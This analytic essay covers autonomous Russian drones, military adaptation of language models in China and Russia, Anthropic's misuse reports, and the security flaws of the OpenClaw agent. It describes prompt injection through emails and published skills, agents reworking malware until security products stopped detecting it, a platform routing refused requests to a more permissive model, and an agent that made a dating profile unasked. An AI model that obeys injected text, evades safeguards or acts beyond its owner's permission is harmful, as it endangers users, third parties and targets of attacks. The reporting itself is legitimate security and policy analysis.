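The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed three people was flying in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air defense officials said that none of them was transmitting radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found Jetson Orins, small computers made by the American company Nvidia for robots and other machines that interpret camera images. The computers were not encrypted, so investigators could see the stored pictures of terrain used to keep the drone on course. They said the code also showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack.

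The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was flying the drone by radio. A pilot could instead have controlled it through an optical fiber. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defense minister on electronic warfare, said in July that Russia was already testing a fiber-optic Molniya, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). But nobody reported finding a cable, and a fiber-optic drone has much less need for a powerful computer.

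It is harder to rule out that the drone was built to fly itself to a point a person had marked on a map and then dive. Such a drone would also have a camera, a computer and no antenna, but it would not be an autonomous weapon, because it would not choose its own target. The drone crashed before it reached the gas station, so its behavior on July 6 does not show which kind it was. Only its code could show that, and outsiders have to rely on the investigators' description of the code.

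Outsiders have checked the computers more thoroughly. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip a recovered Molniya contained. Reporters from *The New York Times* then photographed the computers in two wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed they were Jetson Orins. Bondar considers the chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

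The chips are weaker evidence that the software chose its own targets. Bondar (2026) acknowledges in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that such components do not by themselves confirm autonomy. The same doubt applies to the Nvidia computer in the captured Lancet.

It is also unclear whether the code came from the drone that killed the three civilians. Meduza reports that the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, but the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the newspaper's article. Tu.no reports that the data came from drones that had not exploded. Both reports could be true if another drone in the group came down intact.

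The investigators are Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. The evidence is still better than for the Kargu-2 in Libya or Ukraine's "Terminator mode" test, because there are wrecks, photographs and an identification by the chip's manufacturer. The claim that the drone flew without a pilot is well supported, and it is plausible that it would have picked its own target, but the targeting claim depends on code that only the investigators have described.

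### What people decided

Even if the investigators are right about everything, people made the most important choice, which was to send the drone to a gas station in a city. Russia was attacking gas stations across Ukraine that summer. Oleh Hryhorov, the governor of the Sumy region, counted 13 such attacks there in June and said their purpose was to disrupt fuel supplies, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 6, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026). On July 9, a drone hit another gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed one person, as Censor.NET reported in *Occupiers attacked gas station in Zaporizhzhia*.

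The drone would still count as an autonomous weapon if nobody approved the particular tank it was going to hit. But a choice among the objects at one gas station is much narrower than the choice in Ukraine's reported 2024 test, which covered a whole area.

The three civilians died because the drone failed to fly around or over a building, not because it mistook a person for a propane tank. A drone flying itself to a point on a map could have hit the same wall. The crash is therefore evidence that the navigation was unreliable, but it is almost no evidence of how well the software recognized targets. A more reliable drone might have killed more people, since it would have blown up a propane tank at a gas station where civilians were buying fuel.

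### The V2U

Russia had been using a similar but more expensive drone, the V2U, for at least a year. Ukrainian military intelligence publicly described it in June 2025. Russia was using the V2U mainly in the Sumy region, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*.

The V2U contained a Jetson Orin on a circuit board from the Chinese company Leetop. Its engine, rangefinder and most other parts were Chinese, but the camera sensor came from Sony in Japan and a relay came from an Irish company. Ukrainian intelligence also named two Russian and two Chinese firms involved in making the drone, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*.

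The V2U had only one satellite navigation receiver, probably because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite signals unreliable. Ukrainian analysts thought it navigated mainly by matching images, which generally works like this:

1. Before the flight, somebody loads the computer with pictures of the terrain along the route, each tied to a place on the map.
2. During the flight, the software compares what the camera sees with the stored pictures and looks for the best match.
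3. The match gives the drone's position, and the drone turns back toward its route if it has drifted.

This works without any signal that Ukraine could jam. But pictures taken from above can show where a drone is without showing how tall the next building is. If the AI Molniya relied on such pictures, that could explain the crash in Zaporizhzhia, although no public account gives the cause.

In mid-2025, a Russian pilot could still fly the V2U manually over Ukraine's mobile network, because the drone carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company. Bondar reports that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication. She concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

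In her most disturbing example, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked. Bondar takes this as evidence that the drones chose the target themselves, as a group. She suggests that they may recognize one another by markings painted on their wings, though she says this is an inference. But V2Us still had modems a month later, so a pilot might have noticed the crowd and redirected the drones.

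Further reports came in September 2025. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated summary of Ukrainian press coverage, mentions attacks on groups of people, including at a market, but gives no dates or casualty figures. These reports make it doubtful that the Zaporizhzhia victims were the first civilians harmed by a self-targeting Russian drone. Bondar herself had written in April 2026 that Russia kept developing and deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties. The July strike differed in how much investigators could document, including the victims' names and the drone's route.

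### A cheaper drone with the same kind of computer

Civilian engineers and volunteers designed the Molniya in garages, and Bondar dates the first reports of its use in battle to May 2024. The Russian government then paid for mass production. A basic Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. A pilot flies the standard version over a radio link, and simple terminal guidance takes over if the link fails.

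The AI version of the Molniya has only a camera and a computer, an arrangement that Beskrestnov had previously seen only on the V2U. He thought Russia had used the V2U to train the neural network. The day after the strike, he told an interviewer that the Molniya's network was usually YOLOv5, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). YOLOv5 is a free program that finds and labels objects in images. Programmers around the world use it for civilian purposes, so Russia did not need a secret algorithm or a frontier model to build this weapon.

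On July 3, three days before the strike, Beskrestnov announced that Russia was using the AI version "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). It is hard to tell how many he meant. He said Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds a month, or about 1,000 a day, while Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launches up to 10 a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction. Both figures could be right only if Zaporizhzhia receives a tiny share of the total, and neither is a count of the drones with AI.

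### How the computers reached Russia

A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, which may be more than the rest of a basic Molniya. Nvidia says it sells them to students, developers and startups, does not sell them in Russia and cannot track them after sale. Third-party resellers have plenty of them. According to TechRadar, a chip can pass through several resellers before it reaches a buyer the manufacturer could not legally supply, and each resale makes the final destination harder to trace.

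China is the main route by which restricted electronics reach Russia. Bondar found that after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, direct exports of these electronics from Western countries to Russia fell sharply, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider.

Bondar also examined a Ukrainian database of parts from captured Russian drones and found 705 that were relevant to AI. American companies had made more than half of them, including 57% of the processors, and Chinese companies less than 9%. These figures are compatible with the finding above because they are based on where the manufacturer has its headquarters, not where Russia bought the part, so the Jetson Orin in a Molniya counts as American even if a shop in Hong Kong sold it.

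Some of this trade is recent. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The Orin was marked as manufactured in March 2025, three years after the export restrictions of 2022.

The same computer has turned up in Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Iran designed and Russia now also makes. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* (2025) shows one from a Shahed downed in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes another Shahed version, the MS001. It also quotes Nvidia as promising to cut off any distributor that violates American export controls. An older Nvidia model, the Jetson TX2, was in a Russian ZALA reconnaissance drone.

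### Testing on a city

Ukraine says Russia had been testing AI drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. The drones were immature, as some failed to explode and at least one could not get past an apartment building. Beskrestnov found a circuit that would blow up the drone if anyone opened its cover. The makers had therefore thought about capture, yet they left the computer unencrypted.

Russia can tolerate such failures because each one costs so little. If an AI Molniya costs $1,000, an invented but plausible figure, Russia could buy fifty for the price of one Lancet. Even if 49 of them failed, it would pay no more per hit than it would with Lancets that never missed. The comparison overstates the Molniya's value because the Lancet is a better weapon, but a commander could still accept a very high failure rate without being reckless with his side's resources.

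That arithmetic does not explain why Russia ran the tests over a city. Propane tanks are convenient test targets because they stand still, and Zaporizhzhia is within the drone's range, but Russia could have put some tanks in an empty field. It would also have learned more there, because a drone without a radio cannot send back video of what went wrong. After a strike on Zaporizhzhia, Russian developers may have had to work out the results from other drones or Ukrainian news reports, and they may not know how often the system fails.

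The Russian military seems to have accepted civilian deaths as well as failures. It was already sending ordinary drones to gas stations, where civilians were likely to die even if the drones worked perfectly. It continued after the strike and was still attacking gas stations at the end of July, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure almost 70 across Ukraine* (2026). Indifference to civilians also makes failure easier to tolerate, since a drone that hits the wrong Ukrainian building is then no worse for Russia than one that crashes in a field.

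Autonomy has so far added little to the total harm. United Nations in Ukraine (2026) reported that short-range drones of all kinds killed 89 civilians and injured 588 near the front line in June 2026, the highest monthly number since the full-scale invasion began. In July, UN monitors counted 27 civilians killed and 280 wounded by all weapons in Zaporizhzhia, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*. The three people who died on July 6 would make up about a ninth of those deaths. Russia disregarded civilians' safety without AI, but AI could let it attack places that jamming now protects.

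### Is Russia a laggard?

Russia is behind the frontier in AI research. Bondar notes that its national AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and focuses on applying technology that others have developed. The strategy aims to raise national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. One exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second, would be a modest total for a country trying to compete at the frontier.

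The word fits Russia's drone forces much less well. Ukrainian officials suspect that the main operator of the AI Molniya is the 50th Varyag Brigade, working alongside Rubicon, an elite unit that also trains other drone operators. Both units test Russia's newest drones. Few armies have as much experience using cheap drones under heavy jamming, and the American military is not obviously ahead at this.

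Russia's more ambitious attempts at military AI have gone badly. The drone maker Kronshtadt had been promoting drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it ever used one in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. The garage-built Molniya succeeded because its software had to do much less. Russia was able to deploy an autonomous weapon despite being behind in frontier AI because a free program and a few hundred dollars' worth of hardware were enough.

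Russia had a practical problem with jamming and a cheap partial solution, and most of the risk fell on Ukrainian civilians. It was not desperate in the way that the weaker side in a war might be, since it is larger and richer than Ukraine and could have ended the war by withdrawing. Desperation therefore explains little about why Russia gambled on unreliable technology.

None of this suggests that Russia used autonomous drones because a more cautious country had held back. Gizmodo mentions that the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, allegedly because the company refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. Russia was already using the V2U by then, and neither the V2U nor the AI Molniya depended on a model like Anthropic's.

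Ukraine is also behind in frontier AI and faces the same jamming, yet its defense ministry still requires a person to verify targets. However, Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. If that remains true, the two countries differ more in where they are willing to let an unreliable weapon fail than in how far behind they are.

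## Civilian language models put to military use in China and Russia

People doing military work in China and Russia have used civilian *language models*, which read and write text and computer code, much as Russia's drone makers apparently used YOLOv5. Some downloaded open-weight models and retrained them on military material. Others used Anthropic's Claude over the internet, disguising their location because Anthropic does not offer Claude in either country. Nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but Anthropic can monitor what users ask Claude to do and ban them.

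### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

In February 2023, Meta offered the parameters of a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. That July, Meta released Llama 2 openly, under a license that allowed most commercial uses but banned military ones.

Chinese companies have since taken over much of this work. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026, and all but OpenAI's gpt-oss are Chinese.

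Early open-weight models were much worse than the best closed models, which people can use only through the maker's service or its partners. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, combined four tests into a single score, where 100 would mean the best result of the period on every test. Llama 2 scored about 40, compared with 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had almost closed the gap. Its V3 model scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

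*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index of many tests to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. The Chinese company Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

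Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applies a version of that index to hacking and other computer security skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, some of which have private questions.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its parameters came out | 64 days | Raschka |
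| Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Computer security skills | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Nine tests with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight tests with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The lag is probably longer on private tests. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, which makes a model look closer to the frontier than it is.

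Raschka's method can also underestimate the lag. He calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. Seventy-one days earlier was May 2024, when his data begin, so an older closed model may have reached that score sooner. He also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores with private models before any public model did. If a laboratory holds back a strong model for six months, the measured lag shrinks even though open-weight developers have made no extra progress.

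None of these tests measures military usefulness. A lag of three or four months may hardly matter to an army summarizing foreign news reports, but it could matter a great deal to one trying to break into well-defended computers.

### ChatBIT

ChatBIT is the best-known military adaptation of an open-weight model. A Reuters story carried by The Japan Times in November 2024 described a paper on it by six Chinese researchers from three institutions. Two of these belong to the Academy of Military Sciences, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers built ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to provide information for military decisions.

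They *fine-tuned* a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, which means they trained it further on new examples. Reuters reported that these included about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record contained 500 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, the records would total 50 million tokens. Meta had trained the original LLaMA on a trillion, or 20,000 times as many. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president for AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could achieve much. But fine-tuning needs far less text than the original training because the model has already learned to write.

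Adapting a civilian language model for military use doesn't take much computing power. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes low-rank adaptation as a crucial technique for Chinese researchers and cites the ChatBIT paper on it. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves each table unchanged and trains two narrow ones whose product is added to it. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 25 million values, while two narrow tables of 5,000 by 8 contain only 80,000, about 0.3% as many.

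Accounts disagree about which Llama model the researchers used and when the paper appeared. Reuters identified the model as Llama 2 and dated the paper to June 2024. Cheung dates the paper to March and also connects the model to Llama 2, but he describes it as trained on a trillion tokens and introduced in early 2023. That description fits the original LLaMA better than Llama 2, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens. If the researchers used the original, they could have taken it from the leak without accepting any license.

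The paper about ChatBIT came out 8 to 16 months after Meta released the model. Better open-weight models were released during that time, so the researchers were further behind the frontier than they had to be. For an army, the time it takes to adopt a model may matter more than how far the best downloadable model is behind the frontier.

ChatBIT became famous for the claim that it outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Reuters noted that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance. According to Cheung, they compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, using the BLEU and ROUGE tests.

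The 90% figure for Vicuna seems to be a misunderstanding. When Vicuna's developers announced it in March 2023, they reported that it had about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, which then usually ran on a weaker model than GPT-4. GPT-4 graded the answers. The developers called the evaluation non-scientific.

BLEU and ROUGE are also poor tests of whether an answer is right. Both count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "The laboratory does not build missiles," the answer "The laboratory does build missiles" contains five of its six words but means the opposite. Fine-tuning on military texts teaches a model military vocabulary, which can raise its score even if its answers are no more accurate.

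The researchers also published sample answers, in which ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory accurately and Vicuna described it incorrectly. ChatBIT probably beat a small general-purpose chatbot on the questions its makers had trained it for, but that is not evidence that it came close to GPT-4.

Cheung reports that experts at the academy consider ChatBIT ready for military use, though the researchers had an interest in describing their own prototype that way. Reuters found that the paper did not specify whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and no later evidence has settled the matter. ChatBIT is therefore an example of research rather than confirmed military use.

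Other Chinese papers from 2024 describe work at a similar stage, in settings where a mistake harms nobody. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to help choose how a simulated aircraft should jam enemy radar. The simulation's score for successful jamming rose by about 25–31%. Norinco, a state-owned arms company, studied whether Llama 2 could control the imaginary forces in training exercises.

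In response to the Reuters story, Meta said that its rules prohibited any use by the PLA, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing so much in AI. A few days later, it announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta had presumably been preparing this change for longer than that, because the announcement named more than a dozen partner companies. So although the timing suggests that a frontier company dropped its restraint because a laggard had gone ahead, that is probably not what happened. Meta's ban, like Google's old pledge on weapons, was also not an example of frontier caution.

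### DeepSeek in Chinese military procurement

Chinese forces soon had less need for American models. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering. Its license does not restrict military use. The Jerusalem Post connects the PLA's interest in DeepSeek to "algorithmic sovereignty", a Chinese policy of depending less on Western technology.

It also quotes the US State Department as saying that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to questions from Reuters, according to DroneXL (2025). Military use of its models would not by itself prove the accusation, because the PLA can download them without asking the company.

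Much of the public evidence comes from procurement notices, in which military units describe what they want to buy. Taiwan News, citing Reuters, reports that about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organizations mentioned DeepSeek in 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of documents in six months. The counts may differ because the searches covered different documents.

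Both numbers are small. The procurement platform that the Jamestown Foundation examined posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even 100 notices naming DeepSeek would be one in 45,000. But most of the other notices presumably have nothing to do with AI, and the PLA is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive purchases.

Some of the requests are ambitious. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. But a unit can request something that no supplier is able to build. In November 2024, for example, the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not confirm that anyone had supplied them.

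The evidence of purchases for intelligence work is stronger. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, concludes that the PLA has likely bought generative AI to help analyze public information. A Chinese defense contractor claims to have supplied the PLA with a model based on DeepSeek. The contractor has a commercial reason to make that claim, but it is plausible because businesses already use language models for this kind of task. A wrong summary is harder to notice than a drone crash, so it can mislead a commander without being detected.

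The P60, a military vehicle that Norinco unveiled in February 2025, is the closest example to a fielded machine. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* describes it as powered by DeepSeek and able to carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometers per hour. DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks earlier, which left very little time to design a vehicle around the new model. Norinco may have added DeepSeek to a vehicle that could already drive itself, perhaps to interpret spoken or written orders. Unveiling the P60 also does not make Norinco or the PLA a first deployer.

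The Jamestown Foundation reports that trials of some DeepSeek systems are under way. A trial could count as real use if officers act on the results, but public evidence does not show whether they do.

Work at the Academy of Military Sciences may have moved on from ChatBIT. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a user in China with links to the academy who used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defenses. The software had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. Partway through the project, the user changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The user also connected the software to a language model running on an internal network.

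That user had a private model but still sent the work to an American company, which could read the list of targets and eventually closed the accounts. The most likely reason is that Claude was better at writing the software. If so, even a lag of a few months between open-weight and closed models still matters to Chinese military researchers.

Another user in China had Claude draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to defend ships against torpedoes. Claude also acted as a hostile reviewer to help the user improve each draft. Anthropic thinks the user was connected to a Chinese defense manufacturer that hoped to win approval from the PLA Navy. Much military use of AI may look like this, with a language model speeding up the paperwork for an otherwise conventional weapon.

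### Russian users of Claude

On November 19, 2026, the Ukraine-based news site The Counteroffensive published *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026). Citing Anthropic's latest report, the article claims that Russian operators are "handing their entire espionage and weapons workflows over to AI agents". Anthropic's September report supports this claim fairly well for espionage but much less well for weapons.

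In the espionage case, a group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and arms companies. Western intelligence agencies believe Midnight Blizzard works for Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*.

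Software agents built on Claude took part in almost every stage. They researched targets, helped run deceptive email campaigns, carried out parts of the break-ins and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products began to detect the group's malware, the agents altered and retested it until it went undetected. This weakens a standard defense, because evading each new detection used to take attackers time and skilled labor.

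People still directed the campaign. Anthropic found that humans chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole across the hacking cases. In this campaign, a person also adjusted the agents' instructions when they needed improvement.

Drone technology was one of the group's main interests. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied the parts. Encryption on Ukrainian drones doesn't protect software that spies can take from the company's own computers.

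Anthropic's account has some outside support. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) notes that Microsoft had already described the group's attacks on travelers through hotel Wi-Fi and concluded that AI helped with a significant part of the group's operations. Martin points out that Anthropic did not publish overall figures on misuse. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether such cases are rare or whether the company catches most of them.

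Unreliable agents are less of a problem in hacking than in most military work. If an agent fails to get into nine mailboxes but succeeds with the tenth, the spies still gain access to one. A failure may alert the victim, but the attacker rarely loses anything comparable to an aircraft or a soldier's life. Spies therefore have a reason to use agents early, whether or not they are desperate.

The weapons case is less advanced. Anthropic found that a small team in Russia had used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive FPV drones, in a project called "DronDoc" or "Serafim". The team designed the drones to share information and to use a small onboard language model to decide whether to attack, observe or return. The software could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. If the software worked as intended, the swarm would be an autonomous weapon.

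The team used combat footage from Ukraine to train its image-recognition software to label equipment as "enemy" or "friendly". These labels do nothing to protect civilians because civilians are neither. The demonstration target was a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region.

Anthropic reports tests in simulation and on real circuit boards, but no flights or attacks. It believes the team consisted of freelancers who did both civilian and military work, not a Russian state body. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to the team had been used only for ordinary jobs. The team claimed to have money from the defense ministry and a state research fund, but Anthropic could not verify this. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) compares the fund to DARPA, the US agency for advanced military research.

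Russia was already using the V2U when this project began in May 2026, so the freelancers were apparently behind their own country's drone makers as well as the frontier. Claude may have sped up their work, since a handful of people could attempt a project that would normally need a larger team of programmers.

Another user, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, had Claude look for ways to buy restricted European goods through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. Anthropic found this hard to detect because a request for a price quote or a list of suppliers looks like ordinary business.

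Anthropic banned all these users, but the bans did not erase what they had already made. Claude had saved the swarm software in the team's own files. The small language model on the drones would also have kept working, since it was meant to run without a connection to Anthropic.

The only field test of a weapon described in the report took place in northern Yemen, where a group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and fired one. The test apparently failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to help find out why.

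### Had frontier militaries held any of this back?

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American commanders used Claude for intelligence gathering, target selection and battlefield simulations during strikes on Iran in early 2026. Chinese units that asked for similar tools from DeepSeek for intelligence analysis and planning were trying to match a frontier military, not to get ahead of one that had refrained from using them. It is unclear whether China or the United States was first, because both keep most such work secret.

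Automated espionage is a better candidate for a case in which an actor behind the frontier was the first to use immature autonomous AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group linked to the Chinese government had used Claude against about 30 organizations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. This was one of the first publicly documented campaigns of its kind. But American intelligence agencies may have run similar, unreported operations earlier, and nothing suggests that the agencies had rejected the method as unreliable.

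A language model that decides by itself whom to attack is closest to what Anthropic refused to provide in its dispute with the Pentagon. The Soufan Center (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that Claude lacks human judgment and that using it autonomously could have many unintended consequences. His objection is partly about unreliability, so the refusal counts as caution by a frontier developer. The Russian freelancers tried to build such a weapon, but there is no evidence that they fielded it.

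The American military was less cautious than Anthropic in that dispute. It wanted access to Claude without Anthropic's limits, and when the company refused, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI, also a frontier laboratory, took Anthropic's place by signing an agreement to supply classified military networks, although it set limits of its own.

As with OpenClaw, the Russian and Chinese users were helped more by what frontier developers had released than by what they had withheld. These users relied on Anthropic's ordinary commercial models. Anthropic found no weapons or hacking misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have tighter safeguards.

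In one case in Anthropic's report, a platform that gave biologists covert access to AI models began using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. At least some of the research was intended for a military institute in a country that Anthropic does not name. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. One company's refusals have limited effect when customers can switch automatically to another model, though the platform's continued efforts to reach Claude suggest that its users did not consider the alternatives equally good.

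## Software agents run by hobbyists and hackers

Companies and open-source developers usually release software agents publicly, so it is easier to establish who first used agents than who first used autonomous weapons. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on November 24, 2025. He had spent 13 years building a PDF software company and built the new program in an hour, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* He renamed it several times, once after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and settled on "OpenClaw" on January 30, 2026, when it was already spreading quickly.

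A user typically runs OpenClaw on a personal computer and sends it requests through a messaging app. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the agent breaks a goal into steps, finds and installs the tools it needs, and tries to solve any problems that come up. It interrupts the user only for passwords or payment details. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having full access to the computer and connecting to services such as Gmail and the payment company Stripe. An agent with that much access can delete its owner's inbox or send someone money.

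It is hard to tell how many people used OpenClaw. By March 2, 2026, about 247,000 accounts on GitHub, the website that hosts its code, had starred the project, which works like bookmarking it. The number of users could be quite different, because starring a project doesn't require installing it and many people install programs without starring them. Wang and colleagues call OpenClaw the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026.

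### What went wrong

Users can extend OpenClaw with *skills*, folders of instructions for particular tasks. Anyone could publish one in an online shop. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes how a hacker used the shop to show that the agent was easy to compromise. Cisco's security researchers tested one skill and found that it sent the user's data elsewhere without their knowledge. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) notes that a public database of software flaws lists one in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29.

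*Prompt injection* is much harder to fix than an ordinary flaw, which developers can correct with an update. A language model receives both its owner's request and the contents of an email as text, and it cannot reliably tell which words to treat as instructions. If a stranger's email contains an order, the model may carry it out as though the owner had given it. The same mistake that could make a chatbot give a bad answer could make an agent connected to a payment account send money.

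*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined 180 security problems reported to the OpenClaw project. It concluded that these were not isolated bugs, because OpenClaw repeatedly failed to separate what it should trust from what it shouldn't. It also searched more than 25,000 posts in 13 OpenClaw forums on Reddit and identified only 162 about security, or fewer than one in 150, although the project's own guide had warned users about it. Perhaps most users had no trouble, or had trouble and didn't notice.

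Wang and colleagues ran 12 attack scenarios on a live copy of OpenClaw, using four models from frontier laboratories: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They concluded that the weaknesses were inherent in the agent's design. OpenClaw was therefore immature even when it ran on one of the best models available. A better model would not have solved the problem, because people gave the model too much access and the surrounding software checked too little.

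Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his agent to explore what it could do, and later discovered that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches. The news agency AFP found another profile on the same site that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. The risk extended beyond hobbyists to people like her, who had not chosen to experiment with an agent.

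OpenClaw has since become easier to install, but its default settings are still risky. When version 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026, the technology website The Register noted that users had to switch on the feature that isolates untrusted code.

### What the laboratories were offering

OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, in January 2025, ten months before Steinberger published anything. A frontier laboratory therefore has the better claim to the first agent that uses websites for ordinary consumers. Neurohive's *OpenClaw* points out that OpenClaw runs continuously in the background, unlike Operator or Anthropic's Claude Cowork. OpenClaw was the first always-on agent to become popular. Hobbyists had also played with cruder agents such as Auto-GPT since 2023, so which came first depends partly on how well an agent must work to count.

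Caution probably explains some of the difference between the products. OpenAI ran Operator in a browser on its own servers and designed it to ask the user before it placed an order or sent an email. These limits made Operator safer but less useful, and OpenClaw became popular partly because it did not have them.

But OpenAI also had a commercial reason for these limits, since customers would blame it if its agent emptied their accounts. Steinberger gave OpenClaw away under a license that disclaims liability, which left the risk with the people who installed it. A large company would find it hard to do that with a paid product, even if its managers were relaxed about safety.

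Steinberger told a podcast that he built OpenClaw to answer the question "Why don’t I have an agent that can look over my agents?" This somewhat supports the idea that he was filling a gap. But the claim about cause requires that a laboratory had built such an agent and withheld it because it was unreliable, and his remark is not evidence of that.

The large companies followed in September 2026. OpenAI launched Dots, agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. It offered them first to customers on its more expensive plans, and Fortune reported that subscribers paying $20 a month gained access on December 2. Meta released a competing agent, Muse, at about the same time as Dots. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up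 Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

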